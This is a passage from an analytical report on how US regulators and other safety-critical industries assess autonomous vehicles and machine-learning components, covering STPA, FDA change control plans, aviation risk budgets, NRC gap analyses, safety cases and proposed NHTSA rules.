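A stalled robotaxi also creates work that a stalled ordinary car usually doesn't. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that emergency crews don't bring extra people to drive vehicles away, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). If remote staff are supposed to move the car, the wait in the queue from the previous example adds to the fire department's response time.

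### Whether anyone had to assess these combinations

No federal standard required anyone to assess the combinations that failed. The NTSB noted in its report on the Tempe crash that NHTSA had no required standards for automated driving, or even for automatic emergency braking. Arizona had no process for checking a company's safety plans before the company began testing. ISO 26262 already existed, but it covered malfunctions, and most of Uber's software worked as designed. ISO 21448 and UL 4600 were published after the crash.

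ISO 21448 and UL 4600 were both available by the time of the Cruise crash and the Waymo failures. A developer using ISO 21448 should have looked for unsafe interactions between driving functions, such as the one involving school buses. UL 4600 covers the whole system and gives assessors a long list of unusual conditions to consider. But both standards are voluntary, and neither specifies how large a power cut a remote service should be able to handle.

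In ISO 26262, the "item" is the system under assessment. Koopman and Widen take a driverless car's item to include the infrastructure that supports it during operation, but acknowledge that other readings are possible. A company that drew the boundary around the car alone could assess it thoroughly and still leave out the staff in Michigan. Federal guidance is of little help with this because NHTSA did not open its guidance on remote assistance for comment until July 2026.

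The spaces for naming a violated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard are blank on Waymo's recall forms for problems involving school buses, construction zones and floods. NHTSA and the company handled all three problems as defects, so the assessment came after the cars had failed on public roads.

The space for describing the cause is blank on all three forms as well. Waymo explained the school-bus fault elsewhere on its form, but didn't explain in its flood filing why a car that had detected deep water kept going. These forms are also the company's own account. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash nearly to the tenth of a second from Uber's recorded data, so its findings are stronger evidence than a manufacturer's brief description.

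These cases are also not a representative sample, because journalists and officials notice a car stuck in front of a fire engine but not the many that pull aside. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers make all the same types of mistakes. However, the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver in the Tempe crash would probably have had time to avoid the woman or hit her at a lower speed.

### Analysing the connections with STPA

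System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook, is a method for finding hazards that arise from connections between parts. It treats safety as a control problem. An accident can happen because a part breaks, but also because a working part receives the wrong instruction or receives the right one too late. The method's four steps can be applied to a robotaxi, its remote staff and the road authority.

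**Analysts define the losses and hazards.** The losses include injuries and delays to emergency services. The hazards include a car entering a space it should keep out of, such as a closed lane, and a car blocking a road that others need. Analysts turn each hazard into a constraint. For example, a car must not block an emergency route.

An analyst draws the **control structure**, a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information comes back. The road authority directs traffic with signals, cones and police officers. The car's software controls the steering and brakes. The software also sends questions and video to the remote staff, whose answers influence what the car does next. To draw the diagram, the analyst would have to ask how the city tells the company about a power cut. If it doesn't, the remote staff will learn about the problem from the surge in requests.

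To find **unsafe control actions**, analysts consider four ways each instruction could be unsafe. The table shows these for a remote agent's message that a car may proceed.

| How the instruction could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it when the car needs it | A car waits at a dark signal and blocks an ambulance |
| The agent gives it when it is dangerous | A car passes a school bus with its stop arms out |
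| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent approves a clear junction, but a fire engine arrives before the car moves |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | A car is still acting on permission to use a lane after road workers have closed it |

Analysts work out how each failure could happen. An agent might approve a dangerous move because glare hides the bus's lights or because the question on the screen is leading. An answer might arrive late because of a weak network or a staff shortage. The analysts then write requirements to prevent each scenario. They might require that permission expire when the scene changes, or that the company start taking cars off the road before the queue reaches a set length.

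Analysts using STPA would probably have identified the risk of the wrong answer in Austin, because giving an instruction when it is dangerous is one of the four forms of unsafe control action they have to consider. They would also have identified the risk of late answers during a power cut. But they could not have used STPA to calculate that 350 cars would be stuck or that 30 staff would be too few. That requires a queueing model and measurements of how often cars request help.

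In the Tempe case, analysts would have considered what happens when braking comes too late, and found that Uber's one-second delay depended on an alert driver. They would have seen from Uber's own records of phone use how unreliable that assumption was. They might also have noticed that the software discarded an object's history, depending on how closely they examined its design.

STPA is weaker on perception failures. Analysts can note that a car might fail to recognise a closed lane, but they need test images and road data, not just a diagram, to find which arrangement of cones confuses a neural network. STPA also gives no likelihoods, so analysts can't use it to rank a long list of scenarios or fill in a risk matrix.

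The method can easily seem good at finding failures when their causes are already known. A fairer test would give analysts only the information available before each event and count false leads as well as correct findings. An analysis of Waymo's software in July 2025 could have identified the conflict between clearing a bus's path and waiting for it, but the cars did not show the dangerous behaviour until the August release changed their predictions. Engineers would have had to revisit the analysis for that release, even though the update was not specifically about school buses.

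## How medicine, aviation, nuclear power and defence assess learned systems

Waymo did not need approval to install the August 2025 software release after which its cars drove past stopped school buses. A company generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell software that detects bleeding on brain scans, and again before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety. Aircraft makers, reactor operators and military programmes also need official approval for new safety-critical equipment. Regulators in these fields have therefore had to decide what evidence to ask for when a system includes a learned component.

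The basic difficulty is much the same in every field, and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) traces it to how learned components are specified. Engineers normally write down what a part must do and then test the part against that description. A learned component is specified by its training examples, and nobody can tell from them what it will do in a new case.

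### Medicine

Medical device makers generally follow ISO 14971, an international risk management standard. The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, compares the results with limits it set in advance, and reduces any risk that is too high. It must then judge whether the overall remaining risk is acceptable, which ISO 26262 does not explicitly require of carmakers.

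Engineers often split the probability of harm into the chance that a dangerous situation arises and the chance that it then harms someone. Suppose software misses 5% of brain bleeds, and a radiologist who reads the same scans overlooks one in ten of those. Then 0.5% of bleeds go unnoticed. If the radiologist starts to rely on the software and overlooks half of the bleeds it misses, the figure rises to 2.5%, although the software hasn't changed.

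Kapusta and colleagues mention BS/AAMI 34971, a 2023 companion guide that applies ISO 14971 to machine learning. Retraining was a harder problem for the FDA because its reviewers assess a particular version of a device. A developer may want to retrain a network several times a year, and each new version could need another application.

The FDA now accepts a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA (2024) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and check them, and their likely effects. The agency reissued this guidance in August 2025. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the reissued guidance covers all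 three main routes to market and explains which changes still need a new application.

A plan for the brain-scan software might let the company retrain the network on images from new makes of scanner. It could require the company to test each new version on 300 scans that show bleeds and were not used in training. A version would pass if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate was above 90%. If it found 285 of the 300 bleeds, the interval would run from about 92% to 97%, and the company could install it. If it found only 275, the interval would start at 88%, and the company would have to keep the old version. The plan would also cover side effects, such as extra false alarms that delay other patients. The company would need a new application to use the software to look for tumours, because that would be a new purpose.

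Because the company sets the pass mark before it has the results, it can't lower the mark to suit a disappointing update. But the software can pass on average and still do poorly on one type of scanner. If only 12 of the 300 scans came from an older type, and the software found all 12 bleeds, it could still be missing up to 22% of bleeds on that scanner at 95% confidence. Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a substandard version passes. Suppose the company tries 20 versions that all fall just short of the standard, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

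The FDA authorised Caption Guidance, an early device with a change control plan, in February 2020. It helps nurses and other staff without specialist training position an ultrasound probe to get usable images of the heart. The authorisation shows that the FDA will accept a change control plan, but not that these plans protect patients. To test that, researchers would have to compare the faults that follow planned updates with the faults that follow separately reviewed updates.

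Prior approval doesn't guarantee thorough testing either. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that 126 of 130 devices cleared by the FDA had been tested only retrospectively, on data already collected. Such tests can measure how often software misses a bleed, but not whether radiologists become careless when they use it. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 authorised devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

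In January 2025, the FDA also issued a 67-page draft of broader guidance on managing AI-enabled devices from design to retirement (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The guidance was still a draft in May 2026 (Chen, 2026, *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*).

### Aviation

Aviation regulators set numerical limits on the probability of failures. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and land safely. The average probability of each such condition must be about one in a billion per flight hour or less, and no single failure may cause it. For less severe conditions, the limit is one in 10 million or one in 100,000, depending on severity.

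The one-in-a-billion figure came from a risk budget. When regulators worked it out, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

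The number 100 was arbitrary, but the budget connects an acceptable accident rate for the whole aircraft to a limit for each hazard. Werling and Nolte and their colleagues found such connections vague or missing in the car standards.

Nobody could prove such a rate by flying, because by the 3/n rule it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers combine the measured failure rates of hardware parts, but they don't assign software a failure rate. Under DO-178C, the standard that the FAA accepts for airborne software, the worst possible consequence of an error determines how strictly the developer must work, much as in MIL-STD-882E. At the strictest level, the developer must trace all the code back to written requirements, test every requirement, and show that the tests exercised every decision in the code.

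A neural network too easily meets the demand that tests exercise all of the code, because its code contains few decisions and a handful of images may exercise all of it. Tracing the network back to written requirements fails because none of them accounts for the trained values.

To show how far learned components fall short, the National Academies compare an error rate of 10⁻⁹, which they call a common baseline for safety-critical systems, with a leading vision network's 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The gap is real, but the comparison is rough. The 97.0%, from a 2019 paper, is a rate per photograph and counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. The 10⁻⁹ limit for airliners is per flight hour and covers only disasters. A network that processes 10 images a second handles 36,000 an hour, so if each image were an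 independent chance of disaster, the limit per image would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. However, the great majority of labelling errors do no harm.

The committee doesn't expect current learning methods to close the gap by themselves. It wants engineers to build systems that are safe even though some components are not reliable enough, for example by adding other kinds of sensor. Six sensors that each failed in 3% of cases would all fail together in less than one case in a billion (0.03⁶ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰), but only if they failed independently, as in the example from Werling and colleagues. If heavy rain made all six fail in one case in a million, the combined failure rate would be at least that high.

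The committee also suggests that a component estimate its own uncertainty in each case, so that the system can use a fallback when the uncertainty is high. That would work only if the component's confidence were well calibrated. The detectors that Beemelmanns and colleagues tested were not well calibrated, especially on corrupted data.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. It favours an incremental approach that starts with low-risk uses. SAE International and the European aviation standards body EUROCAE have had a joint committee on machine learning since 2019. Their standard, ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, was still a draft when the FAA published its roadmap.

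The main fix, which European regulators call learning assurance, is to trace requirements to the data as well as to the code. Developers specify what the training data must contain, such as a minimum number of landings in rain at dusk. They check that the data meet the specification, then test the network on separate images from the same range of conditions. A carmaker using this method would have a good chance of finding that its training set contained too few hand-held signs at night, provided that the specification included them.

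Mathematical proof has worked on small networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues analysed 45 networks that an unmanned aircraft could use to avoid collisions, each with 300 artificial neurons. For some of them, they proved that no input within a stated range could produce certain kinds of wrong advice. The inputs were a few numbers, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, so engineers could define "close and straight ahead" exactly. Nobody can define "a pedestrian in a dark coat" that way in terms of pixel values. The National Academies list scaling these proofs to larger networks among the problems that still need research.

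### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses America's power reactors. In 2023 it began to examine whether its rules could accommodate AI, and the Southwest Research Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Texas, carried out the analysis. (Because of an executive order of September 2026, the agency now calls the same technology "super intelligence", as it explains in NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026).)

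The analysts started with the NRC's regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet its regulations and are often more detailed than the regulations. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they asked of each guide whether someone could use AI for anything it covers, whether it is flexible enough to allow that use, and whether it contains adequate guidance for evaluating the AI. Of more than 500 guides, 71 had potential gaps, which the analysts sorted into eight categories.

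| Category | Potential gap |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | The guide assumes that a person does the task |
| Special computations | Too little guidance on how to evaluate a calculation made with AI |
| Testing before operation | AI may need extra tests, including tests of malfunctions and cybersecurity |
| Habitable control rooms | If a plant ran without staff, the aim might change to protecting equipment |
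| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | The guide assumes that people do the checks (the largest category) |
| Safety-related software | The existing guidance is adequate but may need additions |
| Radiation safety | The guide reserves some tasks for certified professionals |
| Training and human factors | It is unclear whether operators must train to take over from AI |

The analysts then looked for conflicts in the regulations themselves and found few. Most regulations require an action without specifying that a person must perform it. Most also leave the method of calculation open. The exceptions are the regulations on emergency core cooling and fracture toughness (how well steel resists cracking), which require models based on physics.

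The NRC concludes that its framework is "generally sufficient" and might benefit from clarification in particular areas. That is a fair judgement of whether the rules allow AI, but a less convincing one of whether they are enough to assess it. For example, a rule that a plant must detect leaking valves would permit the use of a neural network but would not specify how many leaks the network may miss. The analysts themselves found the guidance on AI calculations generally insufficient.

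They recommended new guides on subjects that affect many kinds of equipment, including data quality, systematic tests that cover rare events, and fail-safe design. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) describes how an NRC working group then compared nine ways to proceed. The group's preferred options included a general guide on AI, interim guidance and a desk guide for staff. Its least preferred options included writing new regulations, relying on the AI standards of professional societies, and changing nothing. The group recommended that each branch of the agency choose the form of guidance that suited its work. It also observed that, without guidance, applicants and reviewers find it hard to tell whether an application is complete.

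The NRC and two national laboratories staged a mock review to find out what a real one would involve. Argonne National Laboratory prepared a mock application for software that monitors a sodium purification system (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025, *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like*). The software compares sensor readings with a physics-based model of the equipment and ranks the likely faults by probability. Sandia National Laboratories developed the evaluation method.

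The reviewers asked how the developers had divided their data between training and testing, how they had set the alarm threshold, and what would happen if staff removed a faulty sensor. They also asked how to check that the uncertainty estimates were calibrated, and how to decide that the software needed recalibrating in service. Many of the questions were about using the software in a plant, and the team concluded that developers should consider these questions much earlier.

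Vilim and colleagues leave the question of how accurate the software must be to future work, and say the requirement should be based on the software's effect on the safety of the whole system. Nuclear engineers, like carmakers, therefore still lack a way to relate software accuracy to system safety, even though their industry pioneered probabilistic risk assessment. The case was also easier in some respects, because the equations for a sodium loop are well known, while no such equations exist for pedestrian behaviour. The team discussed a draft of its full report in March 2026, according to the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*.

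The NRC has also studied how to match scrutiny to the stakes. Iyengar (2026), in *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*, lists four factors: how important the equipment is to safety; whether the software describes, diagnoses or predicts its condition; the consequences if the software is wrong; and how well proven the technology is. A new method for predicting failures in an emergency pump would get much more scrutiny than a familiar one for displaying an office chiller's temperature.

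Engineers from the supplier Curtiss-Wright described a typical use of monitoring software at the meeting where Iyengar spoke. The software warned that the oil in a bearing was about 20 °F hotter than expected. The control system indicated that an oil pump was running, but staff went to look and found it stopped. It had tripped shortly after someone turned it on, without raising an alarm. They started a second pump and the temperature fell. If the warning had been false, staff would only have made a short, unnecessary walk to the pump.

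### Defence and federal agencies

The Pentagon uses system safety methods such as MIL-STD-882E and reviews performance, cybersecurity and ethics separately. Kapusta and colleagues, most of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, argue that this separation is a weakness when a system includes AI. As Pavlitska and colleagues warned about cars, separate safety and security teams can miss a weakness that concerns both. A safety board may confirm that a robot's motors and joints are reliable without knowing that a patterned sticker could fool its camera and make the robot move towards a person.

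The paper proposes that all of a programme's evidence support a single claim that, within its defined scope, the system will do what it should without unacceptable risk throughout its life. The programme must also plan how to keep the claim true. Approval would depend on continued monitoring and repeat tests, because both the AI and its surroundings can change. This is a safety case combined with official approval, and it suits the problem of software updates well. But the paper leaves the choice of risk assessment method to the developer and gives no results from a programme that has used the approach.

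A Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces use them. The reviewers can demand evidence before design changes become expensive. They also know who will operate the weapon and can make training a condition of approval.

Civilian agencies have rules for the AI they use themselves. In its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, the White House Office of Management and Budget defined AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such AI, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. It must also monitor the system, train its operators and provide human oversight. Agencies had a year to comply, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing.

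The memorandum sets no failure rate, and the GAO audit showed that agencies readily leave out likelihoods when nobody requires them. The memorandum also does not bind private companies. An agency would probably have to test a driverless shuttle and assess its impact before running it between its own buildings, but a company would have no such federal duty before running the same vehicle on a public street.

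### Which repairs could work for cars

The aviation risk budget could transfer most directly, since a company can draw one up without anyone's approval. At 25 mph, the 2026 death rate for human drivers, 1.02 per 100 million miles, is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. If a robotaxi's budget matched that rate and were split equally among 100 hazards, each could cause about 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, which is close to the limit for an airliner. With 1,000 hazards, the share would fall to 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The result depends heavily on the number of hazards, and the open road has many more kinds than an aircraft's systems. A company would also have to reserve part of the budget for hazards it hasn't thought of.

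Written requirements for training data could transfer to cars too, and ISO/PAS 8800 already guides carmakers toward them. The FAA's distinction between learned and learning AI could also transfer, as long as companies install fixed versions of their software and don't let each car keep training itself.

The NRC's graded scrutiny would need some adapting for driverless cars. Almost any fault in a car's perception or planning could kill someone, so most functions would end up in the top grade, much as almost every hazard in a driverless car gets the worst controllability rating under ISO 26262. Grading would be more useful for updates, because a change to how a car parks at a depot needs less testing than a retrained perception network.

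Change control plans depend much more on prior approval. A device maker writes one to avoid filing a new application for every update. A robotaxi company doesn't have to file these applications, so it gains little by committing to tests and pass marks that a regulator could later hold against it.

Medical device makers can also gather evidence faster than car makers. With 300 scans, a device maker can learn a lot about an error that occurs 5% of the time, and the scans stay the same whatever the software does. A car's decisions change what happens next, so recorded drives are enough to test its perception but not its driving. Releasing an update to part of the fleet first would limit the harm, but also the information gained. At Waymo's usual crash rate and mileage, a tenth of its fleet would have about 1.4 injury crashes in six weeks. If an update doubled the rate, the expected number would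 be 2.8, and nobody could reliably detect the increase from so few crashes.

A plan might still have helped with Waymo's school-bus fault. Engineers would probably have found the problem before release if the tests for a change in prediction software had included stopped school buses. With tests of prediction accuracy alone, the new version might have scored better than the old one and passed. A useful plan for cars would therefore have to list every driving function that uses the changed component's output and require engineers to retest each one.

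The human check is the hardest part to copy. A radiologist can look at the scan again, and plant staff can inspect the pump. Both are trained for the work and usually have minutes or hours to do it. The car in the earlier braking example had 0.3 seconds. Remote staff can help a car that has already stopped, but in Austin a remote agent overruled a car that was correctly waiting for a school bus. Yu and colleagues also point out that sharing control between people and automation introduces hazards, as the case of the safety driver in Tempe showed.

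Fleet size is a smaller obstacle to reviewing autonomous vehicles than frequent software changes. The NRC oversees fewer than 100 power reactors and can keep inspectors at each plant, while Waymo alone has thousands of cars. But those cars run the same software, so a reviewer would have one system to assess, in several cities. That system changes so often that the company would install two newer releases before a reviewer could finish a three-month review.

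## Proposed changes to US assessment of autonomous vehicles

The main changes under discussion in Washington are driving tests for automated systems, written safety cases, duties that continue after a car enters service, and conditions on exemptions from existing standards. Federal officials do not plan to review each release of driving software before a company installs it.

Many of the government's plans appear in the national strategy that the Department of Transportation published on September 3, 2026. The strategy is not binding, as Fischer points out, but it lists the rules and guidance the department intends to write. In *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, the department promises both "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" and further cuts to red tape. These aims are compatible when a rule has no purpose in a driverless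 car, such as the requirement for windscreen wipers, but they are harder to reconcile for exemptions.

### Driving tests for automated systems

NHTSA plans to list the behavioural competencies that an automated driving system (ADS) needs and to write tests for them. According to the regulatory agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget, the tests should be objective, practicable and repeatable. They would account for how a company intends to run its vehicles and where the ADS would be the only driver. NHTSA also wants metrics that predict and track safety outcomes for each competency.

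Tracking outcomes would help with the danger NHTSA raised in 2020, that developers might optimise the wrong thing. If every company's cars passed a track test with a stopped school bus, but one company's cars kept driving past stopped school buses on public roads, NHTSA would know that the test had missed something.

The agency announced this work on March 10, 2026, and scheduled the first formal step, an advance notice asking for comments before it proposes a rule, for October. Officials were still drafting the notice in September, and news reports up to early December gave no sign that it had come out. Claims Journal reported that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish the standard before the president's term ends in January 2029. That leaves about two years for the notice, a proposed standard, another round of comments and a final rule.

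According to Holland & Knight, NHTSA has a three-year, $5 million partnership for this work with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an affiliate of the engineering society that defined the levels of automation. The same organisation hosts the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group that urged NHTSA in September to build its guidance on industry best practices, according to Targeted News Service. Developers know best where their cars struggle, so it makes sense to involve them, but they also have an interest in tests that their cars already pass. NHTSA could reduce that problem by insisting on scenarios from its own recall files, including school buses, closed freeway lanes and police hand signals.

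A more technical objection is that developers can train for a fixed test. If NHTSA always used the same dummy in an orange vest, holding the same sign under the same lamp, a developer could add thousands of images of that scene to its training data. The network might then pass the test every time but still fail to detect a worker in a yellow vest.

Regulators usually address this by publishing ranges of test conditions and letting officials choose any point within them. NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, for example, specifies ranges of test speeds. A standard for the road worker test might vary the distance, lighting, clothing, sign angle and approach speed. Ten values of each would give 100,000 combinations. A developer could still train the network for these combinations, but that would teach it much of what the test was meant to check.

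Such a test would catch common weaknesses more reliably than rare ones. If a network failed in 1% of the combinations, 50 randomly chosen runs would reveal a failure about 40% of the time, and 300 runs would reveal one 95% of the time. If it failed in only one combination in 10,000, 300 runs would miss the failure 97% of the time. A pass would therefore show that a car was competent in ordinary versions of the task, but not that it met a very low limit on fatal failures.

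Chance also causes a legal difficulty. Morrison wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. If the standard required 20 successes in 20 runs, a car that succeeded 99% of the time would fail the test 18% of the time by chance. NHTSA could allow one failure in 20, which would cut that to less than 2%, but less reliable cars would also pass more often. Brake tests raise the same issue in principle, but a manufacturer can design the brakes to stop the car well short of the limit. It is less clear how a developer could build in a comparable margin for recognising a hand signal.

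A federal test would also trigger the ban on differing state standards, so a weak federal test could displace a stronger state one. States would probably argue that permits and traffic rules fall under their power to regulate driving, and courts might have to decide which state rules the federal test displaced.

### Safety cases

The road worker example shows how one small part of a safety case might look:

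- **Claim:** a taxi fails to slow for a hand-held stop sign at night in no more than one encounter in 10,000. With 20,000 encounters a year and one collision for every 20 failures, the fleet would hit one worker every ten years.
- **Evidence:** the network read the sign in all of 2,000 track runs. In 300 other runs, the car always slowed when it detected cones.
- **Argument:** the car hits a worker only if it misses both the sign and the cones. By the 3/n rule, it misses the sign at most once in 667 encounters and the cones at most once in 100. Multiplying the two gives one failure in about 67,000, well within the limit.

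An assessor should notice that multiplying the rates is valid only if the two failures are independent. Both protections depend on cameras working in the dark. If an unlit street hid the sign and the cones together in one encounter in 1,000, the car would fail at least ten times as often as the claim allows. The company would have to test both protections in the same bad conditions, or add one that does not need cameras, such as a feed of planned roadworks from the city. The assessor would also ask whether the track runs resembled real streets.

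The result is no more certain than any other calculation with the same data, but an outsider can see which assumption the conclusion depends on, whereas a risk matrix would contain only the word "Remote".

UL 4600 sets rules for building and checking the whole argument. The developer has to choose and defend the limit of one in 10,000, which the standard does not supply. The standard contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the developer must either deal with each item or explain why it does not apply. UL 4600 also requires the assessor to be independent and calls for developers to reconsider the argument when the system changes.

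Developers must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds in service. In the example, the claim allows an average of two failures a year. If the claim were true, the fleet would have six or more failures in a year only about 2% of the time, so engineers would have to reopen the case if it had six. A car that missed a sign has no record of having seen one, so to count the failures, staff would have to check recordings from places where they knew there had been roadworks.

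NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (January 2025) proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, that would bring independent assessment into federal oversight. Companies would apply to join and report on their operations. Applications would include independent assessments of the company's safety processes, according to a trade group's summary, NTEA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*. In return, companies would get an easier route to exemptions.

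NACTO's *Cities deserve a say in AV STEP autonomous vehicle regulations* explains that city transport officials welcomed the idea of more data but wanted local governments to have a say. The carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), offered comments meant to encourage participation and limit unintended consequences for the industry. The programme's main weakness was that the companies with the most to hide could stay out, particularly if their cars had steering wheels and needed no exemption. NHTSA did not include AV STEP in its July 2026 list of recent work on automated vehicles.

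Congress has taken up the idea too. The SELF DRIVE bill (H.R. 7390, reproduced by Bill Sponsor) would encourage the testing and deployment of automated vehicles and set rules for their design and performance. A January draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026), would add a section on standards for automated driving systems to federal vehicle law. The SELF DRIVE bill includes safety-case duties, as does the BUILD America 250 Act, a broader transport bill that the House has passed.

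The effect of requiring a safety case depends on who reads it. A rule could require a company to keep the document on file, send it to NHTSA, pay an independent assessor to check it, or wait for the government to accept it. Keeping it on file would mainly help investigators and injured people's lawyers after a crash. Only government acceptance would require officials to make a decision before the car entered service, and it would break with self-certification.

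NHTSA may be able to demand safety cases without a new law. A safety case is a poor fit for an FMVSS, because judging an argument requires the kind of opinion that the 1972 court ruled out. But the agency cites its power to require records and reports as one legal basis for the performance rulemaking. It could try to use that power to obtain safety cases while keeping the pass mark for the tests objective.

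### Whether a safety case can be trusted

The best-known objection to safety cases is that a company can start from the conclusion that its product is safe and collect evidence to fit. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed a safety case for it the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, found that they had treated it as a paperwork exercise because they assumed an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway. The safety case missed the dangers that probably caused the fire.

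Engineers at a robotaxi company could make the same mistake by reasoning that a fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes overall cannot have a serious problem with school buses.

Supporters reply that an independent assessor should look for reasons the claims might be false. Nancy Leveson, who helped develop STPA, has argued for building that search into the analysis, so that engineers try to show how the system could be unsafe. The two approaches can work together if STPA produces a list of dangerous interactions and the safety case has to answer each of them.

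Making the assessor independent is harder. If companies choose and pay their assessors, strict assessors may get less work. A regulator could assign assessors at random, publish their main objections or check a sample of their reports. Penalties for leaving out known problems would probably also help. Cruise, for example, omitted from its crash reports that its vehicle had dragged a pedestrian.

None of these replies proves that safety cases prevent deaths. No one has published a comparison of crash rates between robotaxi companies that follow UL 4600 and those that do not, and the missing mileage data would make one difficult. The more modest argument for safety cases is that they can cover remote staff, maps and software changes, which a track test would probably leave out, and that they commit a company to assumptions that later evidence can contradict.

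### Duties after a car enters service

NHTSA's main continuing requirement is the crash-reporting order. Under the latest version, the agency received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving ADS-equipped vehicles between June and the end of 2025. NHTSA says that following up reports on both ADS and driver assistance contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls by July 2026. This is good evidence that the order gives early warning of defects.

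The order still leaves out mileage. The Congressional Research Service lists a change in data reporting among the options for Congress. A useful minimum would be each company's monthly driverless miles, broken down by city and software version. Companies already need much of this information to run their fleets, and publishing it would let outsiders calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo. Companies might object that the figures would reveal their plans to competitors, but delaying publication by a few months would reduce that problem with little harm to safety.

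NHTSA is preparing voluntary guidance on software updates, remote staff and emergency scenes to replace its 2017 document. Fischer expects it also to cover safety management systems. With such a system, Waymo could have settled in advance who had to act, and how soon, when its cars were passing school buses, though its engineers would still have had to find the cause. Waymo installed its correction six to eight weeks after its monitoring recorded the first known event. A company's procedures might require it to restrict the cars near schools within days of a confirmed event, or return to the previous software release if that was safer.

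The association of state transport departments asked NHTSA for more specific guidance that defines oversight levels, data requirements and the conditions for "expanding or restricting operations", according to AASHTO Journal. Setting those conditions would help with rare failures, because a fleet could grow as evidence accumulated and shrink when something went wrong.

*A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), from NACTO, an association of city transport officials, recommends guidance on remote assistance and on firefighters' inability to move robotaxis quickly. In its July letter about emergency scenes, NHTSA promised to meet developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions. Neither a meeting nor voluntary guidance requires companies to act, although NHTSA can still pursue a defect.

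On October 23, NHTSA proposed changes to the lighting standard that include cyan lights for automated vehicles (Carter, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*). A distinctive light could show a police officer that nobody in the car would respond to shouted instructions, but it would not help the car understand the officer's signals.

*Comments on Modernization of FMVSS No 135 To Accommodate ADS Equipped Vehicles* (2026), from AAMVA, the state licensing agencies' association, argues that remote operators who manage any vehicle functions must hold suitable driving credentials, wherever they are. This seems sensible for someone who brakes or steers remotely. It is less clear that it would cover the agent in the Austin school-bus case, who only answered a question while the car drove itself. A licence also would not show whether an agent could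 read a poor video image or handle a sudden queue.

Regulators could instead base requirements for remote assistance on measured performance. They might ask how often agents give wrong answers in staged trials, and how long cars wait when much of the fleet requests help at once. A test during a quiet hour would have missed the problem in the power-cut example, as would a rule covering only staff qualifications.

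A federal driving test might apply only to the software installed at delivery, because that is when certification happens. Existing law forbids a manufacturer from knowingly disabling equipment that a standard requires, but it is unclear whether that would cover a software update that made a car slightly worse at yielding to ambulances. The new standard would need to state which software changes trigger a retest and which driving functions the retest must cover.

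### Conditions on exemptions

Exemptions are the closest thing the federal government has to a licence for driverless cars. A manufacturer whose vehicle does not meet every FMVSS can apply for an exemption to sell it or run it commercially. NHTSA must publish the application, invite comments and find that the exemption serves the public interest. The company must also meet one of four conditions, such as that the vehicle as a whole is at least as safe as one that meets the standards.

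In the past, NHTSA seldom attached terms to these exemptions, and when it did, the terms stayed the same for the life of the vehicle. Since June 2025 it has used a more flexible arrangement. The exemption can subject the company to continuing oversight, while a separate "operational authorization" sets out what its vehicles may currently do. NHTSA can replace the authorization as the technology improves or safety problems appear.

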